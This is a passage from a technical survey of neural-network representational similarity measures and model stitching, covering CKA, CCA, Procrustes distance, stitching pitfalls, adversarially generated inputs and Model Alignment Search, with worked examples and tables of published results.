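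Of the four changes, CKA is invariant only to the swap. Scaling every unit by the same factor, or duplicating every unit the same number of times, would also leave CKA unchanged, because both multiply the Gram matrix by a constant. An affine stitcher can recover the original units from the altered layer after any of the four changes. A stitcher from the original layer to the altered one cannot create the added unit, because the original activations are (0, 0) for both inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The stitch still works, because the altered network's head gives that unit zero weight.

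To analyse these effects in general, Theiss and colleagues split the Gram matrix of a ReLU layer into two parts. In simplified form, with one row per input,

$$XX^{\top}=\underbrace{\sum_j\gamma_j f_jf_j^{\top}}_{\text{essential}}+\underbrace{\sum_k\delta_k u_ku_k^{\top}}_{\text{auxiliary}}.$$

Each $f_j$ is the activity pattern, across the inputs, of a feature the function requires. Each $u_k$ is the activity pattern of a feature whose net effect the network can cancel or absorb elsewhere. We can give the weights $\gamma_j$ and $\delta_k$ any positive values by rescaling the units, without changing the function, so we can make the auxiliary part much larger than the essential part. For example, if we add both of B's units to A, ten times as large and with outgoing weights of zero, the CKA between A and B rises from 0.04 to more than 0.9999, but A's output stays the same.

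Wider networks have more of this freedom. Theiss and colleagues measured similarity by correlating the entries of two uncentred Gram matrices. They proved that the range of possible scores against a fixed reference grows with width until it reaches a limit that does not depend on the function the network computes. If no input is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed), the scores can come arbitrarily close to 1 or −1 for any reference. For 100 photographs that meet this condition, adding 4,949 units to the minimum the function needs is enough.

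Choosing the smallest weights removes this freedom, under the conditions that Theiss and colleagues give. Making a ReLU unit $c$ times as large changes its contribution to the sum of squared weights to

$$c^2\lVert w\rVert^2+\lVert a\rVert^2/c^2,$$

where $w$ holds its incoming weights and bias, and $a$ its outgoing weights. The sum is smallest when the two terms are equal. The unit's weight in the Gram matrix is then $\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert a\rVert$, the size of its contribution to the output, and a unit with no outgoing weight shrinks to nothing.

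Minimizing the weights makes the geometry unique for a given function, but different functions can solve the same task. A and B agree on the four XOR inputs but differ at points between them, such as (0.5, 0.5), where A outputs 0 and B outputs 1. Their CKA is still only 0.06 when both networks are rescaled to have the smallest weights. Two well-trained classifiers that give the same answers on a test set may also differ on other inputs and have a low CKA.

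### Nearly equal outputs

It might seem that two networks must have similar representations if their output probabilities agree closely on every input. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that this is false. They studied models that turn an input into an embedding $f(x)$, store a vector $g(y)$ for each possible label $y$, and assign probabilities by

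$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}}{\sum_{y'}e^{f(x)\cdot g(y')}}.$$

Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models give identical probabilities for every input, and their embeddings and label vectors are varied enough to span the space, an invertible linear map relates the embeddings. Mean CCA is then 1, and a linear stitcher works exactly. This requires more labels than embedding units, and GPT-2 easily has enough, with about 50,000 tokens.

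The guarantee no longer holds when the two models' probabilities are only approximately equal. Suppose one model's label vectors point in different directions around a circle, and each input's embedding is close to the vector for its correct label. A second model arranges the same labels in a different order around the circle. If the vectors are long, both models give the correct label a probability near 1, and they disagree only about labels with almost no probability.

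Nielsen and colleagues built such pairs and increased the length of the label vectors from 3 to 18. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, but mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

An affine stitcher would also fail on such a pair, because it can rotate, reflect, stretch and shift the circle of embeddings but cannot change their order around it. So CCA and affine stitching both indicate that the representations differ, and only the outputs suggest that they don't. This does not conflict with Insulla and colleagues' result on linear heads, which requires that the receiver's head can produce every output. A head that reads only two units cannot produce every combination of scores for ten labels.

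Nielsen and colleagues saw the same kind of rearrangement in two CIFAR-10 classifiers with two-unit embeddings. In one, trucks lay between automobiles and ships, and in the other, they lay between automobiles and horses. The test losses were 1.19 and 1.18, but mean CCA was only 0.55, so similar performance does not guarantee similar embeddings. The pair is weaker evidence about classifiers with nearly equal outputs, because the divergence between these two was about 1.1. Two-unit embeddings also leave unusually little room for ten classes.

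Similar outputs do guarantee similar embeddings if the outputs are compared more strictly. Nielsen and colleagues defined a distance based on how differences in log-probability vary across inputs and labels, which makes it sensitive to unlikely labels. They proved that when this distance is small, the embeddings nearly match after a linear map. The bound was too loose to be informative for their CIFAR-10 models. In experiments on synthetic data, wider networks were closer to each other by this distance and had more similar embeddings.

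### High scores with different functions

Two networks with identical hidden layers but different output weights get perfect similarity scores and stitch together perfectly, because neither method uses the source network's output weights. Csiszárik and colleagues mention a practical case, reported by Mirzadeh and colleagues in 2021, in which a network's accuracy on earlier tasks dropped sharply as it learned new ones, while CKA similarity stayed constant.

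Similarity scores and stitching can disagree when the score is high but not perfect. For example, suppose a network C outputs the value of its first unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, which is 1 for the input (1, 0) and 0 for the other three binary inputs. If C is also given copies of B's two units, scaled up tenfold and with outgoing weights of zero, the CKA between B and C is above 0.9999 and their Procrustes cosine is 0.999.

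Stitching C into B works perfectly, because the stitcher can select the copied units and divide them by ten. Stitching B into C fails with every stitcher, including nonlinear ones. B's activations are (1, 0) for both the input (0, 1) and the input (1, 0), so no function of them can make C's head give different outputs for these two inputs.

A perfect CKA would rule out this failure, but 0.9999 does not. The head depends on a single unit of C that accounts for less than 1% of C's variance, so the score barely drops when that unit's information is missing. A symmetric score also cannot show that stitching between B and C works in one direction and fails in the other.

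Theiss and colleagues proved that this construction always works for ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For any two functions, a wide enough network computing one can have a table of similarities as close as desired to that of a network computing the other. Training may not produce such networks, and weight decay discourages them because it penalizes large units that contribute nothing to the output.

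### Tests against behaviour

These constructions show that scores can mislead, but not how often they do in practice. *Evaluating Representational Similarity Measures from the Lens of Functional Correspondence* (2024) states that differences in behaviour should correspond to differences in internal similarity, a criterion that researchers can test on trained networks.

*Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) introduced a systematic way to test whether a similarity measure responds to changes that affect what a representation can do (sensitivity) and ignores changes that do not (specificity).

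One test of specificity compared BERT language models trained from different random seeds. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one model was farther from layer 7 of another than from any other layer in its own model. CKA distinguished the second model's layer 7 from the first model's layers 4 and 10 more clearly than PWCCA did. Procrustes distance distinguished layers that were at least four or five apart.

To test sensitivity, they deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer, starting with the smallest, and trained a linear classifier on what remained to predict the sentiment of sentences. The classifier was right 80% of the time with the whole layer, compared with 50% for guessing. The table shows how much they had to delete before each measure gave a larger difference than it gives between two models trained from different random seeds.

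| Measure | Components deleted | Classifier accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | About 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

Deleting a component cannot be undone, so it falls outside every invariance class, and each measure's score depends on how heavily it penalizes the loss. Ding and colleagues rescaled every matrix to the same total size, which makes Procrustes distance ignore the same linear maps as CKA. CKA was still much less sensitive to deletions, because it squares the variances, which gives small components even less weight.

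They then ranked pairs of representations by distance and by difference in accuracy, and measured how well the two rankings agreed. Across benchmarks with 30,480 examples in total, Procrustes distance did consistently well, while CKA and the CCA measures each had clear weaknesses. On one set of models, no measure predicted accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of data significantly better than chance.

Hayne, Jung and Carter (2024), in *Does Representation Similarity Capture Function Similarity?*, deleted units from networks and observed the effect. This method, called ablation, is closer to stitching because it alters the activity inside a working network. Klabunde and colleagues report that the deleted units were in the linear layers of ImageNet classifiers, and that Procrustes and CKA tracked the changes in function better than the CCA measures did.

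The advantage of Procrustes and CKA does not hold everywhere. *ReSi* covers 24 measures, 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests compare similarity scores with differences in accuracy or in individual predictions. The other four test whether a measure can distinguish networks trained in different ways, or layers at different depths. Averaged over the tests, CKA ranked first for language, eighth for vision and eleventh for graphs.

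The following table gives results for one architecture and dataset in each domain. Each number is the correlation between a measure's scores and the similarity of the networks' output probabilities, so higher is better.

| Measure | Linear maps ignored | Graphs (GraphSAGE) | Language (BERT) | Vision (ResNet-18) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Orthogonal, isotropic scaling | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
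| Procrustes, rescaled | Orthogonal, isotropic scaling | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| SVCCA | Orthogonal, isotropic scaling | 0.23 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Procrustes, not rescaled | Orthogonal | −0.18 | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Permutation matching | Permutations | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| PWCCA | Different for each matrix | 0.38 | −0.32 | 0.13 |

No invariance class is consistently best. CKA and SVCCA ignore the same linear maps, but their correlations on the graph networks are 0.58 and 0.23. Changing the class can also make a large difference. The two versions of Procrustes differ only in whether the researcher first scales each matrix to the same size, yet their correlations on the graph networks are 0.63 and −0.18. On BERT, the unscaled version did slightly better. For vision, Jaccard similarity, which checks whether each input has the same nearest neighbours in both networks, was the best measure overall.

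These rankings are weak evidence about which measure best predicts stitching. The prediction-based tests in *ReSi* compare the outputs of intact networks, and nearly all its tests use the last hidden layer, where an affine stitcher mostly shows whether the source's features suit the task. Ding and colleagues trained new classifiers on many of their representations, whereas stitching keeps the receiver's head frozen. A measure could do well in either benchmark and still miss a small direction that the head depends on.

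## Stitchers that fit too much, and stricter causal tests

A stitcher trained on the task can create the match it is meant to detect. Suppose a layer gives one list of activations per input, and the source's activations form a tight cluster for each class. The stitched network classifies correctly if the stitcher moves each cluster to a place where the receiver's head gives the right label. An affine map of $p$ units can send $p+1$ points to any $p+1$ targets, as long as no point is a weighted average of the others (with negative weights allowed). Nine units are therefore enough for ten clusters, regardless of why the source put each input in its cluster.

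The cat, dog and truck activations from the first example, (3, 1), (3, 3) and (0, 2), meet this condition. The affine map

$$(x,y)\mapsto\big(6-\tfrac12x-\tfrac32y,\;\;2+\tfrac12x-\tfrac12y\big)$$

sends the cat to the dog's position, the dog to the truck's and the truck to the cat's. If we stitch the network to itself with this map, the head labels every cat a dog. On data whose labels are shifted in the same way, the stitch is perfect, even though it equates a cat with a dog.

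### Different cues, different tasks and random noise

Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, ran this test on MNIST handwritten digits. They stitched a network to itself and shifted the labels by one, so the stitcher had to make the head classify a 7 as an 8. The stitched network could match the original's accuracy, especially at later layers.

They mainly asked whether stitching can distinguish networks that rely on different cues. They gave the digits coloured backgrounds and trained ResNet-18 classifiers on several versions of the data. A "digit" network learned to classify digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, and a "colour" network learned to classify the background colour behind random digits. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using images in which colour and digit always agreed.

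The stitched network was more accurate than the intact digit network at all five layers tested. A source trained on plain patches of colour, with no digits, also passed. The test images had the same link between colour and digit as the images used to fit the stitcher, so accuracy could not show which cue the stitched network was using. Images with mismatched colours and digits would probably have shown it.

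The colour network might carry information about shape that it doesn't use, and the stitcher might recover it. To rule this out, Smith and colleagues used a receiver trained on greyscale digits, and fitted and tested the stitcher only on plain colour patches. The receiver scored 99.0% on its own digits. The stitched network scored 100% on the colours at every layer, although its input contained no shapes.

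Smith and colleagues also tested stitching without a source network. For each of ten classes, they drew one random vector and made 6,000 copies with noise added. Stitching these artificial activations into the digit network caused no loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell when they increased the noise so that the clusters began to overlap, as the cluster explanation predicts.

The same thing happened with larger networks, though not at every layer. The table gives top-1 accuracy in percent for ResNet-50 networks. The Stylized network learned from a version of ImageNet in which texture does not predict the class, so it had to rely on shape. The birdsong network learned to recognize ten species from images of sound frequencies.

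| Source and receiver | Before block 1 | Before block 3 | Before block 5 | Before the last layer | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 61.5 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 17.6 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (ten classes) into birdsong | 15.4 | 25.0 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

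The baseline is the receiver's accuracy on its own task, except in the first row, where it is the Stylized network's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. The birdsong result is less surprising because, by top-1 accuracy, the stitch beats the baseline only just before the last layer, where the head is linear and the test mostly measures whether the source's features separate the classes. The noise result is stronger evidence because that stitch already works before the third block, with many nonlinear layers after it.

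The failures in the table are ambiguous. Smith and colleagues suggest that the Stylized network separates its classes too poorly to stitch into the ImageNet network, since it reached only 56% top-1 accuracy on its own task. They ran each of these experiments once and trained every stitcher for 20 epochs without tuning, so some of the early layers might have stitched successfully with better training.

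These experiments also weaken the case for using a negative penalty to show that the source has the better representation. The colour network's layers improved the digit network, but at some layers the digit network's also improved the colour network, and each representation can't be better than the other. Even stitching the digit network to itself raised its accuracy. Some of the gain may come from training the stitcher, which was trained on images in which colour and digit agreed. The digit network had not been trained on such images. Inserting the same kind of stitcher into the intact receiver, as Mai and colleagues did with their vision models, gives a fairer baseline.

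### What an untrained source can rule out

In Bansal and colleagues' control, untrained sources had a high penalty at later layers. This is compatible with the successful noise stitches. The deep layers of an untrained network do not separate images by class, so a simple stitcher has no clusters to move, whereas the random vectors in the noise stitches were already separated. The control shows that the stitcher cannot separate the classes by itself, but not that it preserves the meaning of existing clusters.

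A source that has finished sorting its inputs should therefore stitch into almost any earlier layer of a receiver, and Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues found that pattern in *Model Stitching*. They trained 16 small ResNets on CIFAR-10, each with one or two blocks in each of four stages, and stitched every block of each network into every block of every network, giving 256 ordered pairs of networks. Each source layer fitted all the receiver layers at the same or an earlier relative depth, although they had expected it to fit only one or two at a similar depth. The pattern also appeared between ResNet-18 and ResNet-34.

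Their untrained controls scored low almost everywhere, with two exceptions. An untrained source worked when both layers were near the input, where the stitcher could easily undo the few random layers. An untrained receiver worked when both layers were near the output, for a similar reason.

Hernandez and colleagues considered two explanations. Networks may discard detail layer by layer until only the class remains, so the stitcher needs to pass on only the class. Or the stitcher may produce activations unlike the receiver's own that still lead to the right answer, which they called "hacking". To test the second explanation, they measured how far the stitched activations were from the receiver's own. The distances were usually larger for stitchers trained on the task than for stitchers trained to copy the receiver's activations, but not by the many orders of magnitude they had predicted, and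 they judged the test inconclusive. The two explanations are also compatible, since a stitcher that has only the class to work with can't reproduce the detail in an early layer.

### Activations the receiver does not normally produce

In *How Not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, Balogh and Jelasity tested the second explanation more directly. They trained ten ResNet-18s and ten small vision transformers on CIFAR-10 and fitted affine stitchers between all pairs of layers, both by direct matching and by task loss matching. They initialized every task-trained stitcher from the direct match.

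They began with two sanity checks. Within one network, each layer should be most similar to itself. Between two networks with the same architecture, each layer should be most similar to the layer at the same depth in the other network. The table shows how often each method passed.

| Method | Same network, ResNet | Same network, transformer | Two networks, ResNet | Two networks, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
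| Task loss matching | 63.8% | 24.2% | 35.3% | 10.0% |
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 100% | 100% | 66.4% | 11.9% |
| Direct matching, by fitting error | 100% | 100% | 92.5% | 25.2% |
| Linear CKA | 100% | 100% | 96.1% | 34.8% |
| Procrustes distance | 100% | 100% | 19.2% | 18.3% |
| PWCCA | 100% | 100% | 12.5% | 8.3% |

Random guessing would score 12.5% among the eight ResNet blocks and 8.3% among the twelve transformer blocks, so PWCCA did no better than chance between networks. No method did well on pairs of transformers.

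Many failures of task loss matching within a single network may be near-ties. In one ResNet-18, activations from the last block kept 100% of the network's accuracy, to the nearest percent, wherever Balogh and Jelasity inserted them. A layer stitched to itself also kept 100%, so tiny differences in accuracy decide which layer counts as most similar. The check shows that accuracy distinguishes layers poorly once the source has separated the classes, but it does not show that the stitched activations are abnormal.

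Balogh and Jelasity trained a separate detector for each layer to distinguish the layer's activations on CIFAR-10 images from its activations on unrelated images. They then used AUROC to measure how well the detector separated stitched activations from the receiver's own. The score is 0.5 if the detector cannot separate the two sets and 1 if it separates them completely. The detectors were never trained on stitched activations, so a high score did not come from learning a stitcher's peculiarities.

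When task loss matching connected block 8 to block 1, the stitched network kept all its accuracy, but the detector's AUROC was 1.00. In the reverse direction, accuracy fell to 40% of the original and the AUROC was 0.98. Even stitching block 6 to itself gave an AUROC of 0.89. Training had started from the identity map, so the affine stitcher had moved away from a perfect match to activations that the block does not normally produce. By contrast, direct matching gave high accuracy only where the detector did not flag its activations as abnormal.

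A successful task-trained stitch therefore shows that the head can use some transformed version of the source's activations, but these transformed activations may be very different from any the receiver produces itself. Balogh and Jelasity still recommend the method for showing incompatibility. If such a flexible stitcher fails even though its training went well, the source probably lacks something the head needs.

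### Smaller families, direct matching and both directions

Restricting the stitching family limits where the clusters can be moved. An orthogonal map with a shift preserves distances, so it cannot relabel the cat, dog and truck as the affine map did. That would require moving the cat and dog, which are 2 apart, to the dog and truck positions, which are 3.2 apart.

This protection fails when all the class centres are equally far apart, because a rotation or reflection can then send any class to any other. Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020 that the last hidden layer of a classifier approaches this arrangement late in training, and named it neural collapse. At such a layer, even an orthogonal stitch may show little more than that both networks separate the same number of classes.

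A more detailed task also constrains the stitcher more. Almudévar and Ortega proved that if two layers contain the same information about a detailed label, they also contain the same information about any coarser label computed from it. The reverse is false, since two networks may both separate animals from vehicles when only one separates cats from dogs. The most detailed task is reconstructing the input, which is impossible from a layer that holds only information about the class.

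Direct matching doesn't reward the stitcher for producing unusual activations that the head still classifies correctly. Balogh and Jelasity compared direct matching with other measures on Ding and colleagues' tests of sensitivity (removing directions from a layer) and specificity (comparing layers across training runs). The table gives the range of rank correlations (Kendall's τ, higher is better) between each measure's scores and differences in classifier accuracy, over two architectures and three datasets.

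| Measure | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Direct matching, by accuracy | 0.67 to 0.81 | 0.74 to 0.89 |
| Linear CKA | 0.49 to 0.78 | 0.71 to 0.93 |
| PWCCA | 0.62 to 0.84 | 0.30 to 0.76 |
| Procrustes distance | 0.55 to 0.73 | About 0 to 0.93 |

Direct matching was the most consistent method, though not always the best. It can miss an affine map that would have worked, as it did in Csiszárik and colleagues' experiments. When Hernandez and colleagues trained stitchers only to copy activations, accuracy was still poor after 30 epochs, while stitchers trained on the task needed four epochs.

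Stitching in both directions and reporting the worse result guards against a good score that arises only because the source contains more information than the receiver. It is less effective when the two networks build their clusters on different cues. When colour and digit always agree, a network that uses colour and one that uses the digit both separate the ten classes, and Smith and colleagues found layers where stitching between them succeeded in both directions.

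### Inputs that produce the same activations

Athanasiadis and colleagues tried to make stitching sensitive to cues, in work first posted as *Model Stitching by Functional Latent Alignment*. One part of their method is a new way of fitting the stitcher. Direct matching compares activations only at the stitching point, and task loss matching compares only outputs. Functional latent alignment compares the layers in between as well. Let $b_l$ be the part of the receiver from the stitching point up to layer $l$. The stitcher $s$ minimizes the average over inputs of

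$$\frac1m\sum_{l}\frac{\lVert b_l(s(r_A(x)))-b_l(r_B(x))\rVert}{\lVert b_l(r_B(x))\rVert},$$

where the sum covers $m$ layers, from the stitching point to the last layer before the output. The division keeps layers with large activations from dominating. An error at the stitching point that later layers cancel costs less than it would under direct matching, while a stitcher that gets the right answer by an unusual route pays for it at every layer.

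The other part concerns what they call "invariance". In their sense, a network is invariant to a change of input that leaves its activations the same. For example, a network that responds only to colour gives a red 3 and a red 8 the same activations. This is independent of the invariance of a similarity measure, which concerns the transformations of activations that the measure ignores. If two inputs have the same activations, they still do after an invertible map transforms those activations.

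To find such inputs, Athanasiadis and colleagues start with random noise $x'$ and adjust its pixels for 200 steps, until the source's activations $r_A(x')$ nearly equal those for a training image $x$. They fit the stitcher on the generated inputs and test it on ordinary images. With direct matching, for example, the stitcher learns to turn $r_A(x')$ into $r_B(x')$. Since $r_A(x')$ is almost the same as $r_A(x)$, it also learns to turn $r_A(x)$ into $r_B(x')$. That target is right for $x$ only if the receiver also gives $x$ and $x'$ the same activations. Otherwise, the stitcher fails on real images.

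This works only if the fitting method uses the receiver's response to $x'$. Direct matching, functional latent alignment and training on the receiver's output probabilities all use it. Training on the correct labels does not, because each generated input keeps the label of its original image.

Their score compares whole lists of class probabilities rather than just the top answers. If the receiver gives probabilities $p$ and the stitched network gives $q$, the agreement is

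$$\frac{p\cdot q}{\max(p\cdot p,\;q\cdot q)}.$$

With $p=(0.9,0.1)$ and $q=(0.6,0.4)$, both networks choose the first class, but the agreement is only 0.71.

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched four sources into one ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10: the same network, a copy trained from another random start, a network trained first without labels, and a network trained on images containing a coloured pixel that indicated the class. Ordinary stitching gave high agreement in the deep layers for all four, whichever fitting method they used, so even matching the later activations did not reveal that one network relied on a different cue. With the generated inputs, agreement for that network quickly fell to chance. For the other sources, agreement fell less the more their training resembled the receiver's.

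A second experiment tested whether a stitcher would use a cue that neither network had learned. The source network was trained on ten ImageNet classes and the receiver on CIFAR-10, and the coloured pixels appeared only in the data used to fit and test the stitch. Athanasiadis and colleagues measured how much agreement fell when they swapped the pixel colours between classes. Under ordinary stitching, every fitting method, including direct matching, relied on the pixels. Using the generated inputs greatly reduced this reliance, often to almost nothing.

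Their method also changed an earlier conclusion. Balogh and Jelasity had reported in 2023 that networks trained to resist adversarial examples (images altered slightly to cause mistakes) stitch well with ordinary networks. On the generated inputs, the two kinds of network looked less similar, and resistant networks agreed with each other more than any other pairing did.

The generated inputs can be very unlike photographs. Two ordinary networks may respond differently to them even if they use the same cues on real images, so a low score may partly reflect behaviour far from the data. Athanasiadis and colleagues acknowledge that no true measure of functional similarity exists that could settle this. A check on ImageNet also failed, because stitching a large vision transformer to itself and training on its output probabilities did not recover the identity map. No fitting method was best on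 every measure, since those that gave the highest agreement on transformers also relied more on unseen cues.

CKA can use the same inputs. Following an idea from Jones and colleagues (2022), Athanasiadis and colleagues generated a matching input for each test image and computed CKA between the two networks' activations on the generated set. Like the new form of stitching, this version of CKA revealed differences that the standard version had missed. But the new stitching and the new CKA could give considerably different results for the same pair of layers. Changing the inputs does not change which transformations CKA ignores, and CKA still does not take the head into account.

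### Swapping only the aligned part

In all these tests, the stitcher replaces the receiver's activations entirely. Grant's Model Alignment Search replaces only part of them. The method learns one invertible map for each network, $Q_A$ and $Q_B$, each a rotation or reflection times a scaling factor. These maps turn both sets of activations into shared coordinates, in which a chosen number of positions should hold everything that affects behaviour. The rest should hold activity that doesn't matter. A test has four steps:

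1. Run network A on one input and network B on another, and record their activations $h_A$ and $h_B$ as columns.
2. Convert both to the shared coordinates, $Q_Ah_A$ and $Q_Bh_B$.
3. Overwrite the chosen positions of B's list with A's values and leave B's other values in place.
4. Convert the result back with $Q_B^{-1}$, let B continue from there, and check whether it now does what A would have done.

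For layers of equal width, steps 2 to 4 give B the activations

$$h_B'=Q_B^{-1}\big((I-D)\,Q_Bh_B+D\,Q_Ah_A\big),$$

where $D$ is a diagonal matrix with ones at the chosen positions and zeros elsewhere. If both maps are the identity and the first position holds a count, swapping A's (7, 2) into B's (3, 5) gives (7, 5), and B should continue as if it had counted to seven.

Grant trains the maps on swaps from A to B, from B to A and within each network, then reports the accuracy on new examples for the worst direction. The swaps within a network push the relevant activity into the chosen positions, because replacing only the first position would give the wrong behaviour if the count also depended on the second.

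If $D$ selects every position, the method becomes stitching with the map $Q_B^{-1}Q_A$ in one direction and its inverse in the other. Both are orthogonal maps with isotropic scaling, which are the linear maps that leave CKA unchanged. The method also needs only one map per network, so comparing ten networks takes 10 maps instead of the 90 that separate stitchers in each direction would require.

Grant tested the method on small networks that read a series of symbols and then had to output the same number of response symbols. Some were GRUs, recurrent networks that carry one list of activations from each symbol to the next. Others were two-layer transformers, which can access all the earlier symbols.

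For pairs of GRUs, swaps worked well at both the input embeddings and the hidden state, but the RSA score for the embeddings was low. Most of this disagreement came from the choice of correlation, since replacing Spearman with Pearson brought RSA close to its maximum. The disagreement is therefore weak evidence against correlational measures in general.

The comparison between GRUs and transformers is more informative. Their hidden states had moderately high CKA and RSA scores, but swaps between them mostly failed. Grant and colleagues had already shown that these transformers recount the original symbols at every step instead of storing a running total, so overwriting the activations at one step has little effect on later steps. Researchers can tell from recordings that both networks' activations vary with the count, but not that only the GRU depends on the stored value later.

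A full replacement, as in stitching, can hide differences between networks. Between GRUs, a rank-2 stitcher transferred the behaviour almost perfectly, while Model Alignment Search needed about four dimensions. Grant points out that a stitcher needs only one adequate set of activations for each behaviour, and that it may use source activity that has no effect on the source's own behaviour. Model Alignment Search makes a partial swap, which has to work alongside the receiver's remaining activity.

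The method can also isolate one kind of information. Grant trained GRUs to respond with the count itself, the count modulo 4, or the count rounded to a multiple of 3. Swaps within a single network showed that each network had a count variable, but swaps between networks trained on different tasks worked less well, so the networks seem to store the count differently. In GRUs trained on arithmetic, the number of remaining operations matched the counting networks' variable better than the running total did.

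The results were less clear when Grant fine-tuned copies of a DeepSeek language model with 1.5 billion parameters on toxic or non-toxic text. Toxic copies aligned better with each other than with non-toxic ones, but non-toxic copies aligned no better with each other than with toxic ones.

Researchers can often record brain activity but not replace it. Grant simulated this case by forbidding swaps into one network during training. The maps instead learned to produce activations close to recorded examples that had the right count. When Grant then tested swaps into that network, they worked better than swaps from a stitcher fitted to recordings alone. Checking such a result in a real brain would still require a way to stimulate it.

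Grant acknowledges that Model Alignment Search doesn't guarantee that the swapped positions are free of irrelevant activity. Most of the evidence also comes from very small networks. The method wouldn't necessarily detect the difference between Smith and colleagues' colour and digit networks, because if both hold the class in a few directions, swapping those directions could give the right behaviour in both networks.

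### Why the maps must be limited

Every test in this section uses linear or affine maps. With an unlimited stitcher, the test becomes trivial. Suppose no two inputs have exactly the same source activations. A sufficiently flexible stitcher can then recognize each input from its activations and output whatever the receiver would have produced:

$$s(r_A(x))=r_B(x)\quad\text{for every input } x.$$

The stitching penalty is at most zero for every such source, trained or not.

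Partial swaps do not escape this problem. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a similar result for distributed alignment search, the method on which Grant built. That method compares a network with an algorithm instead of another network. It learns an invertible map that gives each variable of the algorithm its own positions, then checks whether swapping those positions changes the network's output as changing the variable would change the algorithm's. According to the theorem, if the map can be any invertible function, every algorithm for a task matches every network that performs the task, under five conditions:

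- The possible inputs are countable, as texts and digital images are.
- Different inputs always have different activations, at every layer.
- Every layer has activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network performs the task correctly.

The second and third conditions matter most. Because the activations identify the input, the map can compute any variable of any algorithm from them. After a swap, the inverse map can produce activations that lead to whatever output the algorithm requires. The map then carries out the algorithm, so a perfect result gives no information about how the network works.

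Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps even for networks that do not perform the task. In one experiment, a small network had to decide whether two pairs of vectors both matched or both differed. With a nonlinear map, swaps produced the algorithm's answer more than 80% of the time in a network with random weights. In another experiment, Pythia language models read sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other, and had to supply the recipient's name. With an eight-layer nonlinear map, swaps worked almost perfectly in a model with 410 million parameters at every stage, even before training began, although the model started to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps.

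Orthogonal maps gave more informative results. For the same Pythia model, their success roughly followed the model's own progress on the task. In the small trained network, they worked well in early layers but much less well in the third. Nonlinear maps worked in all three layers, so they did not show where the network kept each variable.

Testing on new data is another safeguard, because the theorem guarantees that a map exists, not that a map fitted to some inputs will work on others. When Sutter and colleagues tested the language models on names absent from the maps' training data, the nonlinear maps failed. The earlier near-perfect scores had come from new sentences containing names from the training data, so an ordinary train-test split was not strict enough.

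Linear maps, however, can miss information that a network encodes nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues recommend linear maps when there is reason to think the relevant features are linear, but otherwise they know of no principled way to choose how complex a map should be. Even an orthogonal map sometimes made swaps succeed more often than the model succeeded at the task, which suggests that this map, too, had learned part of the task.
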